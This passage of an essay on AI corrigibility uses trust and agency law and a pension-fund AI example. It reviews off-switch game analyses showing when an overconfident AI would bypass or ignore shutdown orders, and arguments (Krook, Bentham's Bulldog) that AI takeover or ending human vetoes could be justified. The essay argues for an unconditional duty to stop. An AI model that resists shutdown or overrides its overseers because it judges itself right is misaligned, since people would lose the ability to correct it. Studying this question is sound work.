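An AI with a trustee's duties could be obliged to ignore an order to shut down, such as the pension members' vote. A judge can remove a human trustee who wrongly carries on. But an AI that obeys shutdown orders only when it agrees with them might ignore the judge's ruling too.

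Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 with a list of conditions, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out. The AI must shut down when someone presses its off button. It must not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it, and any new AI it builds must be corrigible too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal. This last condition makes the others hard to meet, because a machine with almost any goal achieves less of it when switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of fetching coffee, which a machine can't do once it is switched off.

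### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) explores how to give an AI its own reason to leave its off switch alone. It describes an AI considering an action that may help or harm a human. The AI can act at once, bypassing her; tell her its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The AI aims to do whatever is good for her, but it is unsure what that is, and she cannot write it down completely.

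If the human always decides correctly, the AI never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she will allow the action if it is good for her and switch the AI off if it would harm her. Even an AI that is 99 per cent sure of its plan gains a little by waiting, because she would stop it in the 1 per cent of cases where the plan is wrong. An AI that is completely sure of its plan gains nothing by waiting, and expects to do worse if she might make a mistake.

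The argument for deferring to a human depends on her decisions reflecting what is good for her. If lightning operated the off switch at random, the AI would do better to disconnect it.

So this AI obeys as a trustee would, because the human's order to stop is evidence that stopping is good for her. An agent would instead stop because his principal has the right to stop him. When the evidence is weak, the AI has little reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler who presses a big red button has probably not noticed a fault in its driving, so they think it would be irresponsible to show her the button.

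### When confidence ends deference

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, with *p* above one half. She blocks a good action by mistake at rate *e*, and allows a bad one by mistake at the same rate. If the AI acts alone, the average result is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If it defers, the result is +10 when the action is good and she allows it, −10 when the action is bad and she allows it, and zero when she blocks it. The average is

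10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*).

Deferring is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The table shows the results for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time.

| AI's confidence, *p* | Acting alone | Deferring to her | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

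As the AI learns what she wants, *p* rises. Her reliability and the AI's goal stay the same, but once *p* passes 0.9, the AI expects to do better by bypassing her. Engineers who tested the AI when *p* was 0.6 would have seen it ask her every time.

The same thing happens if she has already told it to stop. At *p* = 0.6, her order reduces the chance that the action is good to about 14 per cent, so the AI stops. At *p* = 0.95, the chance is still 68 per cent after her order, so the AI would decide that she is probably mistaken and go ahead.

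Higher stakes can favour deferring. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, an AI with *p* = 0.95 gets 4.5 on average by acting alone and about 8 by deferring to the same human. Deferring would remain better on average unless she were wrong more than about a third of the time.

The human in the worked example errs equally often whatever is at stake, whereas the human in the original paper errs mostly when little is at stake. For instance, someone who wrongly blocks a purchase worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time would wrongly block one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. The original paper's assumption is generous to the pension members, who can probably spot a mistake in a retiree's address more easily than a flaw that could ruin the fund.

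With this kind of human, and an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for what the AI gains by waiting:

Δ = *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*

Here *μ* is the value the AI expects from acting, *σ*² measures its uncertainty, *r* is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The term |*μ*|*c* is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random, and *σ*²*r* is what it gains because her decisions carry information. That gain shrinks towards zero as the AI's uncertainty does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects the assumptions about bell curves and error patterns as typically unrealistic. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the AI's choice depends on five statistics.

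### When the confidence is misplaced

The *p* in these calculations is the AI's own estimate. Suppose the AI is 95 per cent confident, but its actions turn out well only 60 per cent of the time. It acts alone and gains 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5. If its actions turn out well only 40 per cent of the time, it loses 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 3. The AI cannot detect its overconfidence by checking its arithmetic, and when it bypasses the human it loses the corrections that might have revealed the problem.

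A wrong estimate of *e* has the same effect. An AI with *p* = 0.8 should defer to someone who errs 10 per cent of the time, but will override her if it thinks she errs 30 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's argument that an AI which starts with wrong assumptions about a human's rationality or values can resist correction even under a framework designed to prevent that.

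Designers could make the AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the AI can learn what the human wants only from her. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide. The pension AI could do this by reading the members' emails.

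### An incomplete model of what people want

An AI can also be overconfident because it has left out something people care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from her orders and disobeys when it thinks she has made a mistake. If the estimate leaves out features that matter to her, the robot disobeys too often. If it includes features that don't matter, the robot obeys more often than it needs to, but still serves her better than a blindly obedient robot would.

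Suppose the pension AI assumes that members care about the size of their pensions and how much those might vary, but not about whether anyone can check the strategy. It could then explain a vote to stop a profitable strategy only as a mistake. It would conclude that the members make a lot of mistakes and give their next vote less weight. If its model of the members had many more features, even silly ones such as a dislike of foreign shares, the AI could explain the vote in more ways and so would have more reason to respect it. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

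Milli and colleagues also propose a test. A robot that has heard only one order should nearly always obey it, because it can usually find some preferences that make the order sensible. If it would disobey even then, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. This test could catch the pension AI's error early. But it depends on the robot learning from orders in the way the researchers assume. Even then, it can only show that a feature is missing, not which one.

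Milli and colleagues still conclude that in the long run a robot should decide for itself when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model would always do better than a blindly obedient one. This is true in their setting, but it doesn't much help people who cannot tell whether the robot's model is perfect.

### When each side knows something the other does not

A human who reasons perfectly may still lack facts that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, extends the off-switch game to this case and finds that an AI may do best by avoiding shutdown, even though it and the human want the same thing.

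For example, suppose the pension AI is thinking of buying a local bus company. From the accounts, it knows whether the company is sound or shaky. The members do not, but they have heard whether the town's biggest employer is about to leave, which the AI has not. The four combinations are equally likely, and the purchase is worth this much to the fund:

| | Employer stays | Employer leaves |
|---|---|---|
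| Company is sound | +10 | +2 |
| Company is shaky | +10 | −10 |

If the AI always asks, the members say yes when the employer is staying. When the employer is leaving, they say no, because they can't tell a sound company from a shaky one and the average of +2 and −10 is −4. The purchase is then worth 5 on average. If the AI buys sound companies without asking and asks only about shaky ones, the average is 5.5. The AI therefore does slightly better by bypassing the members, even though every decision they made was reasonable.

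If the AI told the members whether a company is sound, they could approve every sound purchase, and the fund would get its 5.5 with the members still in charge. More communication never reduces the best result the two sides can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues found that in some games, limited communication can make the AI defer less, because it makes possible better plans in which the AI asks less often. The AI in their game also has no motive to lie, whereas the pension members want the power to stop the AI partly in case it is lying.

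### Obedience that does not depend on doubt

Some newer work tries to make an AI accept shutdown no matter how confident it is. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to alter any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept shutdown. Unlike the off-switch game, this does not require an AI that already tries to do what is good for the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, keeps the AI's goals separate instead of adding them into one total. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this scheme as lexicographic, meaning that the goals are strictly ranked. If accepting shutdown ranks above doing the task, no gain from the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that a small set of goals ranked this way makes an AI corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. In the proof, an off switch counts as working if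 the AI actually ends up off when it waits and the human says "off".

These designs resemble agency more closely than the off-switch game does, because the AI's opinion of the order no longer matters. But the proofs apply to an AI that has exactly the goals they describe, and training gives developers much looser control over a model's goals. *The Veto Variable* reports a more hopeful idea from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. He thinks training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable.

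*The Oversight Game* examines the more ordinary case in which humans have time to check only some of what an AI does, and when they should check.

### What developers now require

Three large developers have published rules on how their models should respond to correction. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The document borrows the word "principal" from agency law, calling those whose instructions Claude should follow its "principal hierarchy". Claude may object strongly to a correction through legitimate channels, and may refuse to help with a project it finds abhorrent, like a "conscientious objector". But it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself out of the company's control. Claude does not owe this obedience to everyone who might control it, such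 as someone who has stolen the model.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the rules for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 version told models to obey users and developers except in certain categories of harmful request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must also use good judgement where instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A new section requires models to stay correctable, reveal errors and risks, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them much alike in philosophy and practice.

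Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

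| Developer | Requirement | Closer to the duty of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Object to a correction if need be, but do not resist it | An agent |
| Anthropic | May refuse to take part in an abhorrent project | An agent, who can also resign |
| OpenAI | Do not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown | An agent |
| OpenAI | Use judgement where instructions are silent | An agent with wide discretion |
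| OpenAI | Put the company's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's | A trustee, bound by terms that the person served did not write |
| Microsoft | Accept shutdown | An agent |
| Microsoft | Fail at the task rather than work around the rules | A trustee, whose strictest duty is to follow the terms |

All three companies want an AI to obey, as an agent would, when someone with authority tells it to stop. None lets a model continue because it has calculated that stopping would be worse. The ranking of instructions, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command, is more like a trust, with the company in the settlor's place. The pension members would be users, near the bottom of that ranking. The rules against resisting shutdown would make the AI obey whoever has the authority to stop it, but they don't by themselves give the members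 that authority.

Asking a model to care about outcomes is also in some tension with asking it to stop on command. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach, which the comment describes as making models obey orders. These people fear that a model with long-term goals of its own will more easily conclude that it should undermine human control for the greater good. The contrast between OpenAI's approach and Claude's constitution is probably weaker now that OpenAI has also organised its rules around values.

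All these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic also has specialised models that the constitution does not fully fit. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used the draft in training.

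### An unconditional duty to stop

A principal's power to end an agency is a good model for an off switch because the principal can use it even when wrong. An AI bound in the same way would have to obey the pension members' vote even if it had correctly warned them about the cost.

The worked example gives a rough estimate of this rule's effect. If a human errs 10 per cent of the time and an AI is justifiably 95 per cent confident, always deferring to her loses 0.5 per decision compared with letting the AI act alone. If the AI's actions turn out well only 60 per cent of the time, always deferring gains 3 per decision. Always deferring is therefore better on average if more than one in seven such AIs is overconfident to that degree. A well-calibrated AI would already have allowed for those odds and lowered its confidence to 90 per cent, at which deferring loses nothing. The duty to defer is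 needed for an AI that has not done this, and people have no good way to tell which kind they have when nobody can monitor it.

A mistaken stop is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken refusal to stop. The members can restart the strategy, though they may have lost money in the meantime. If the AI wrongly refuses to stop, they may not get another chance to stop it.

Sometimes stopping does harm that nobody can undo. The off-switch game assigns a value of zero to switching the AI off, but the value is far lower if a surgical robot freezes with an artery open or a flood barrier stops halfway down in a storm. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites Carey and Everitt, who require that shutting an AI down should not itself cause harm. Designers can meet this requirement by deciding beforehand what the AI does when told to stop. The robot might clamp the artery and call a surgeon. The pension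 AI might make no new investments from the moment of the vote and hand its existing ones to a human broker within thirty days. Someone other than the AI should set that deadline, because the AI could claim to need ten years to sell everything safely.

None of this helps if no human can take over the work. If only an AI can operate a town's flood barrier, the town can't safely switch the AI off during a storm. The town should deal with this before it gives the AI the job, for instance by keeping some trained operators.

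An abusive order is a different problem. Suppose the pension AI starts to uncover payments to the mayor's brother, and the mayor tells it to stop. Under agency law, only the principal has the right to stop an agent, so the AI may ask whether the mayor has authority over the fund. But it should not ask whether his order is wise, because an AI that disagrees with an order could too easily persuade itself that the person who gave it had no authority. The check should therefore be simple and easy for others to repeat, such as looking for a certified vote or the signatures of two named officials. If the AI is still in doubt, it could pause for a day while the auditor confirms the order. A day's pause costs little for most investments, but an AI that stopped for every unverified message would be easy to sabotage.

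Much the same answer applies to the toddler in the car. Her parent should hold the switch, and the car does not need to assess how sensible the person pressing it is.

If the mayor does have authority, the AI must stop, even though he is abusing that authority. The drawback is that the members would have to rely on the auditor, the courts and the press, as they would if he had dismissed a human investigator. The AI would not have to help him further, and could still refuse an order to delete the records or pay his brother, because refusing does not keep it running against anyone's will.

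Retraining an AI needs stricter conditions than stopping it, because a mayor who could retrain it might train it to steal, which a stopped AI cannot do. Agency law is little help here, because a principal can dismiss her agent but cannot change his character. The town might let its treasurer stop the AI without anyone else's approval, but require the treasurer and the auditor to agree, and the members to vote in favor, before anyone retrains it.

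## Whether an AI trustee would make humans its wards

An AI trustee that always stops when told to could still end up running people's lives if they came to depend on it so heavily that they never told it to stop. Its beneficiaries might then gradually become its wards.

A ward loses some legal rights that a trust beneficiary keeps. The grandson who cannot make his trustee buy a motorcycle can still borrow money for one, sign a lease, marry, or sue the trustee, because the trust limits only what he can do with one fund. But if a court puts someone else in charge of the retired bus driver's money, a loan agreement she signs may not bind her.

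Only a court can turn a beneficiary into a ward, but an AI trustee could acquire much of a guardian's power without anyone appointing it guardian. If a retired teacher depends on the town's pension fund for her rent and food, whoever controls the payments can influence how she lives. The AI's mandate might expand from managing her money to making choices for her. It might then treat her objections as evidence that she cannot judge for herself, and stop explaining its decisions. Eventually she and everyone else might forget how to manage without it.

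### From the fund to the member's life

Suppose the town lets its pension AI make extra payments to members in hardship. To decide who needs help, the AI asks about rent, debts and health. It finds that members who smoke ask for help more often, so it offers larger payments to those who take a course on quitting. A year later it makes the course compulsory for anyone who wants a payment. By then the AI is using pension money to change how people live, even though it can show that members gained on average at every stage.

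*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook 2025) gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car built to prevent harm might refuse to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The car's job is road safety, but by refusing the trip it also decides whether she sees her friend. Rost expects constant pressure to widen the mandate of any AI that outperforms every human institution.

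Trust law gives some protection against this. A trustee must use each power for the purpose it was given for, so if the payments exist to relieve hardship, she cannot use them to stop people smoking. An enforcer could also spot the breach easily, because reading the condition doesn't require understanding any investment strategy. But a settlor may attach conditions about how a beneficiary lives, and some American trusts pay out only to people who stay sober or finish college. The protection therefore depends on the trust's terms. If they required the AI to "promote the members' welfare", the compulsory course would probably be allowed.

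### Objections treated as symptoms

Suppose the members vote to stop the AI's investment strategy, and the AI expects that stopping it will cost them 3 per cent of their pensions. The AI looks for an explanation and finds that the vote followed an alarming newspaper article, and that the members who voted to stop are older than the rest and know less about investment. It concludes that they were frightened and confused, and gives less weight to what they say next time.

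Nobody has declared these members incapable, and a court would have to consider each of them separately before doing so. The AI makes its estimate without a hearing, and the members may never learn about it. They would also find it hard to disprove, because an angrier complaint might look like more confusion.

Some instructions come from people who lack the capacity to decide, such as a retiree with advanced dementia who might tell the AI to send her savings to a stranger. Boeglin, who opposes AI guardianship, still thinks an AI should not ignore signs of diminished capacity. He discusses a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who told a chatbot he was considering suicide and later killed himself. The chatbot never directed him to help, alerted anyone or stopped playing its character. Boeglin thinks a human fiduciary would probably have had a duty to stop the role-play.

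An AI that alerts someone in such a case leaves any decision that follows to a human, so it is not acting as a guardian. The pension AI could likewise hold the retiree's payment for a day and call a person she had named in advance.

### When explanations stop

At first the AI sends members a quarterly letter about what it bought and why. As the strategy becomes more complicated, the letters grow longer and fewer people read them. The town asks for a one-page summary, and later for a single figure. After ten years the members know the fund's value but not its risks, even though nobody has hidden anything from them.

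The members need explanations even if no human can follow the strategy. The AI can still tell them how much they might lose in a bad year, how long it would take to withdraw their money, and which companies profit from its choices. They could use those facts to decide whether to continue.

Members who are given no explanations are also more likely to look incapable. In England, anyone assessing a person's capacity must first try to explain the decision in a suitable way. A member who has heard nothing about the fund for ten years would do badly on a test of how well she understood it, even if her mind were sound.

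### Skills that people stop using

Some of the most direct evidence about loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks at how doctors who had started using such software performed without it.

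Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before its introduction, nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still about 31 per cent lower.

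The fall may have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study compared two short periods in one country, so the season or a change in patients may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors still found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

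A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

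| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma or cancer) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' final figure looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination.

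The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are consistent with a small decline, but not one as large as in Poland. The two studies may be compatible, because the Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 millimetres. A doctor who had begun to miss only polyps that small would score lower on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did twenty-five or fewer examinations in the final phase, which is too few to show much about each doctor.

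Evidence from office work is weaker. Krook cites a Microsoft survey of 319 people who use AI at work, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that AI caused the difference.

It is therefore unproven that doctors who kept practising lost skills over a period of months. The pension fund would be a more extreme case. If the AI ran it for fifteen years, the town's treasurer might forget how to choose investments, and a treasurer appointed in the twelfth year would never have learned.

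Losing a skill does little harm while the AI is working. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of twenty randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. The loss matters when people have to do without the AI, as the pension members would right after stopping it out of distrust. If nobody in the town could run the fund, the members might be too afraid to vote against the AI. They would not be wards in law, since they could still hire another manager. But if every other town had also relied on AI, there might be no competent manager to hire.

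### Being outmatched and lacking capacity

Krook expects this dependence to end in something like a conservatorship over the whole human race, even if AI serves human interests perfectly. He makes four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and nothing can make up for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it makes no sense to decide for themselves and get worse results.
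4. Institutions will come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

He compares the outcome to Britney Spears's conservatorship and argues that the loss of freedom would outweigh better finances, careers and love lives.

The first assumption is too strong if it covers every loss of autonomy, because people reasonably accept a general anaesthetic. It is much more plausible if it covers only permanent losses that affect most of a person's life.

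The analogy with conservatorship depends on the fourth assumption. Someone who lets an AI choose her dinner can choose it herself tomorrow, whereas Spears could not simply take her decisions back. People would be in Spears's position only if banks, employers and courts stopped accepting decisions made without AI. This could happen in some areas. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Figures like these have already led some people to ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving.

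Krook also writes that an AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over because humans would make worse decisions. The law of guardianship does not support this, because a person's legal capacity does not depend on whether someone else would decide better. If it did, the pension members could become wards simply because a developer had released a better model.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom Krook cites, compares a superintelligent AI dealing with humans to an adult who can talk a three-year-old into almost anything. The comparison is a fair warning about manipulation. But a three-year-old needs a guardian because she does not understand traffic or money, regardless of how intelligent the adults around her are.

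English law can protect people who are outmatched without taking away their rights. If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, the courts presume that he used improper influence. He must prove that she decided freely, often by showing that she had independent advice. If he fails, the court can cancel the gift, but the client still manages her own affairs. A similar rule could invalidate any extension of the pension AI's powers that the AI had recommended, unless the members had taken advice from someone independent of both the AI and its developer.

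Boeglin rejects AI guardianship for a different reason. He assumes, in passing, that it would make AI harder to align with what people want, because a guardian must regularly substitute its own judgment for their wishes. He is probably right. When an AI is supposed to follow instructions, a user's complaint gives its overseers simple, good evidence that something has gone wrong. Complaints would be much weaker evidence about an AI guardian, because even an excellent guardian would get them when it overruled people for their own good.

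### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. The argument against an AI guardian on this ground has three premises:

1. It is wrong to interfere with a competent adult's choice about her own life purely for her own good.
2. The people the AI serves are competent adults making choices about their own lives.
3. An AI that overrules them because it knows better interferes in this way.

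The first premise comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that power can be justly used over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Mill reasoned that people usually know their own circumstances best, and that they develop judgment by using it. An AI might weaken his first reason by knowing more about a person's circumstances than she does. But his second reason would matter more if people were starting to lose their skills.

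Joel Feinberg defended the premise in *Harm to Self* (1986) without relying on claims about who knows best. He compared an adult's authority over her life to a country's authority over its territory. A neighbouring state may not invade merely because it would govern better. Feinberg accepted what he called soft paternalism, which means preventing a choice that is not really voluntary, or delaying it to find out whether it is. In Mill's example, a bystander may hold back a man who is about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

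Holding the retiree's payment for a day is soft paternalism of this sort. The exception would be dangerous if an AI could decide for itself which choices were voluntary, because in almost every choice, people lack some knowledge that the AI has.

Gerald Dworkin was more permissive in his essay "Paternalism" (1972). He thought rational people would agree to some restrictions as insurance against their own foreseeable lapses. But he wanted the authorities to prove that a restriction was needed, and to use a less restrictive method if one existed, even at greater expense.

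The second premise is weaker for the pension vote than for one retiree's decision to spend her own savings on a boat. If 60 per cent of the members vote to stop, the other 40 per cent lose money too, and taxpayers may have to cover a shortfall. Mill's rule therefore does not settle whether the vote should be followed, and the majority has to rely on its right to decide what happens to a shared fund.

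Mill's exceptions also show how easily the word "competent" can be abused. Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for decades, excluded both children and whole peoples from his principle. He accepted despotism over peoples he considered backward if it aimed to improve them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating everyone less capable than its model as incompetent.

The third premise is true of an AI that ignores the vote because stopping would make the members poorer. It is less clearly true of an AI that continues because the members agreed to terms that require it to, since that AI would be enforcing their own earlier decision.

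### Prior consent

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Dworkin used the story to show how a person can authorise others to overrule him later.

The AI researchers Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to help people flourish, but worry that this could turn into paternalism. They separate "consented guidance", in which a user authorises an AI to help her act on her own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Under consented guidance, Boeglin's recovering gambler could tell his AI assistant on a good day to refuse all bets for a year.

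Ulysses's order covered one danger, which he could describe beforehand, and it expired once the ship had passed the Sirens. The crew had to know only where the ship was, not whether he was thinking clearly. The pension members could adopt a rule with similar limits. If they feared selling in a panic, they could require a second vote two weeks after the first before anyone sold the fund's investments. The AI would still have to stop making new investments after the first vote.

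A standing order to ignore the members whenever the AI thinks they are wrong would have none of these limits. It would be closer to selling oneself into slavery, a contract Mill thought the law should not enforce because it would destroy the freedom that normally justifies letting people make their own agreements. The order would also bind people who joined the fund later and had never given it.

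### The objection from domination

A second objection would apply even if the AI never overruled anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. A slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone is still dominated, because the master could change his mind.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligent AI. He starts from a remark in 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep humans as pets if we are lucky. Sparrow's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

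1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it can effectively challenge it when it fails to serve their interests as they see them.
3. A superintelligent AI would have power over humans that they could not check.
4. It would therefore make humans unfree, however well it treated them.

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator if nobody can resist him. He thinks people would be unfree even under an AI guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that could not act against people would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also warns that permanently fixing an AI's motives might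 lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests. He concludes that there is strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

The first premise is very demanding. Taken literally, it might imply that any large group of neighbours dominates a person living alone, since they could force their way in together. There also seems to be little difference between an AI that will certainly never want to harm people and one that cannot want to. But nobody can yet give such a guarantee, so in practice Sparrow's argument does not depend on that difference.

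The third premise concerns how much power an AI has, whatever its legal role. A human trustee has power over her beneficiary, but a court can stop her, so she does not dominate him in Pettit's sense. The same would be true of a pension AI if the members could switch it off and had enough information to know when they should. An AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it would dominate people even if it were their agent by contract. The objection is therefore strong against AI that nobody can stop and against any trust without an effective enforcer, but it does not show that trusteeship itself makes people unfree.

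Pettit also proposes a practical test of freedom, the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The pension members could watch for similar fear or deference toward the AI. If a retired firefighter hid his smoking from it, or praised its work before asking for a hardship payment, he would already be treating it as a master.

### Dahl's critique of guardians

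The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for government by people who supposedly know best, an idea that goes back to Plato. He argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that such rulers would need to know what is good for everyone, want to bring it about, and have the technical skill to do so. He thought no identifiable group had ever met this standard. He also distinguished taking expert advice from giving up final control. A patient may follow her doctor's advice for years and still refuse an operation.

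Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought guardianship required and humans could not attain. Dahl's doubt about motives would remain, since people would still have to establish that the AI wanted what was good for them. Knowledge would not settle every question either. The AI might correctly calculate that a safer fund pays 3 per cent less, but whether the safety is worth the lower return depends on how much the members value safety.

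Even an expert with good motives would need another basis for authority. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better gives someone a right to rule. The pension members can accept that the AI's forecast is right and still ask why that entitles it to decide.

### The case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks that humans should eventually hand over most major decisions to AI, but only under strict conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. It should be good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences, and change its values when it finds good reason to. It should also have done well at less important work, such as running a company.

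An AI that met these conditions could be more virtuous than humans, more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, such as torturing prisoners, and ours is unlikely to be the first to avoid serious moral error. According to the essay, most future minds will probably be digital, and humans may ignore their welfare.

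Bentham's Bulldog gives three answers to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans. First, keeping humans in power could disenfranchise a far larger number of digital minds. Second, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI made decisions about the rest of the universe. Third, few people object to denying children the vote, which suggests that voting may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

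The offer of the solar system gives the critics much of what they want, because people who controlled everything near them would hardly be wards. The comparison with children is less convincing. A child gets the vote when she reaches a fixed age, but adults who lost their say because an AI was wiser would have no set time at which they got it back.

The essay also opposes giving humans a veto, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would play worse if an amateur could veto his moves. But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and Carlsen's results are public. The pension members need a veto partly in case the AI is serving someone else's interests. The veto will sometimes cost them money if the AI meets all the conditions, but it may be the only thing that saves the fund if people have wrongly concluded that the AI meets them.

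Bentham's Bulldog wants any early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. That would work only if the AI obeyed the result and people still knew how to govern. A commenter on the essay, published by the research organisation Forethought, also warns that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's values, so whoever controlled a ruling AI would capture every institution at once.

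Another commenter there argues that most people already have almost no political power but still run their own lives, and that they might live more freely under a benevolent AI ruler. This is a good reply to the claim that losing influence over government makes a person a ward. One voter rarely changes a national election, but she can still choose her job, her friends and her home.

But millions of voters can remove a government together, which gives it a reason to respect those private choices. If people lost their collective power as well, they would keep their private freedom only as long as the AI allowed it. Similarly, each pension member is safer because a majority of members can stop the AI, even though no member can do so alone.

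### Safeguards against becoming wards

Some safeguards could stop an AI trustee from turning into a guardian, as long as people can still switch it off. The simplest is a fixed mandate. The pension fund's terms could let the AI invest the money and make payments, but forbid it to make those payments depend on how members live. An enforcer could easily check whether the AI was following these terms. The AI would still have some influence over members who had no other income, so the town should let a human official decide individual requests for hardship payments.

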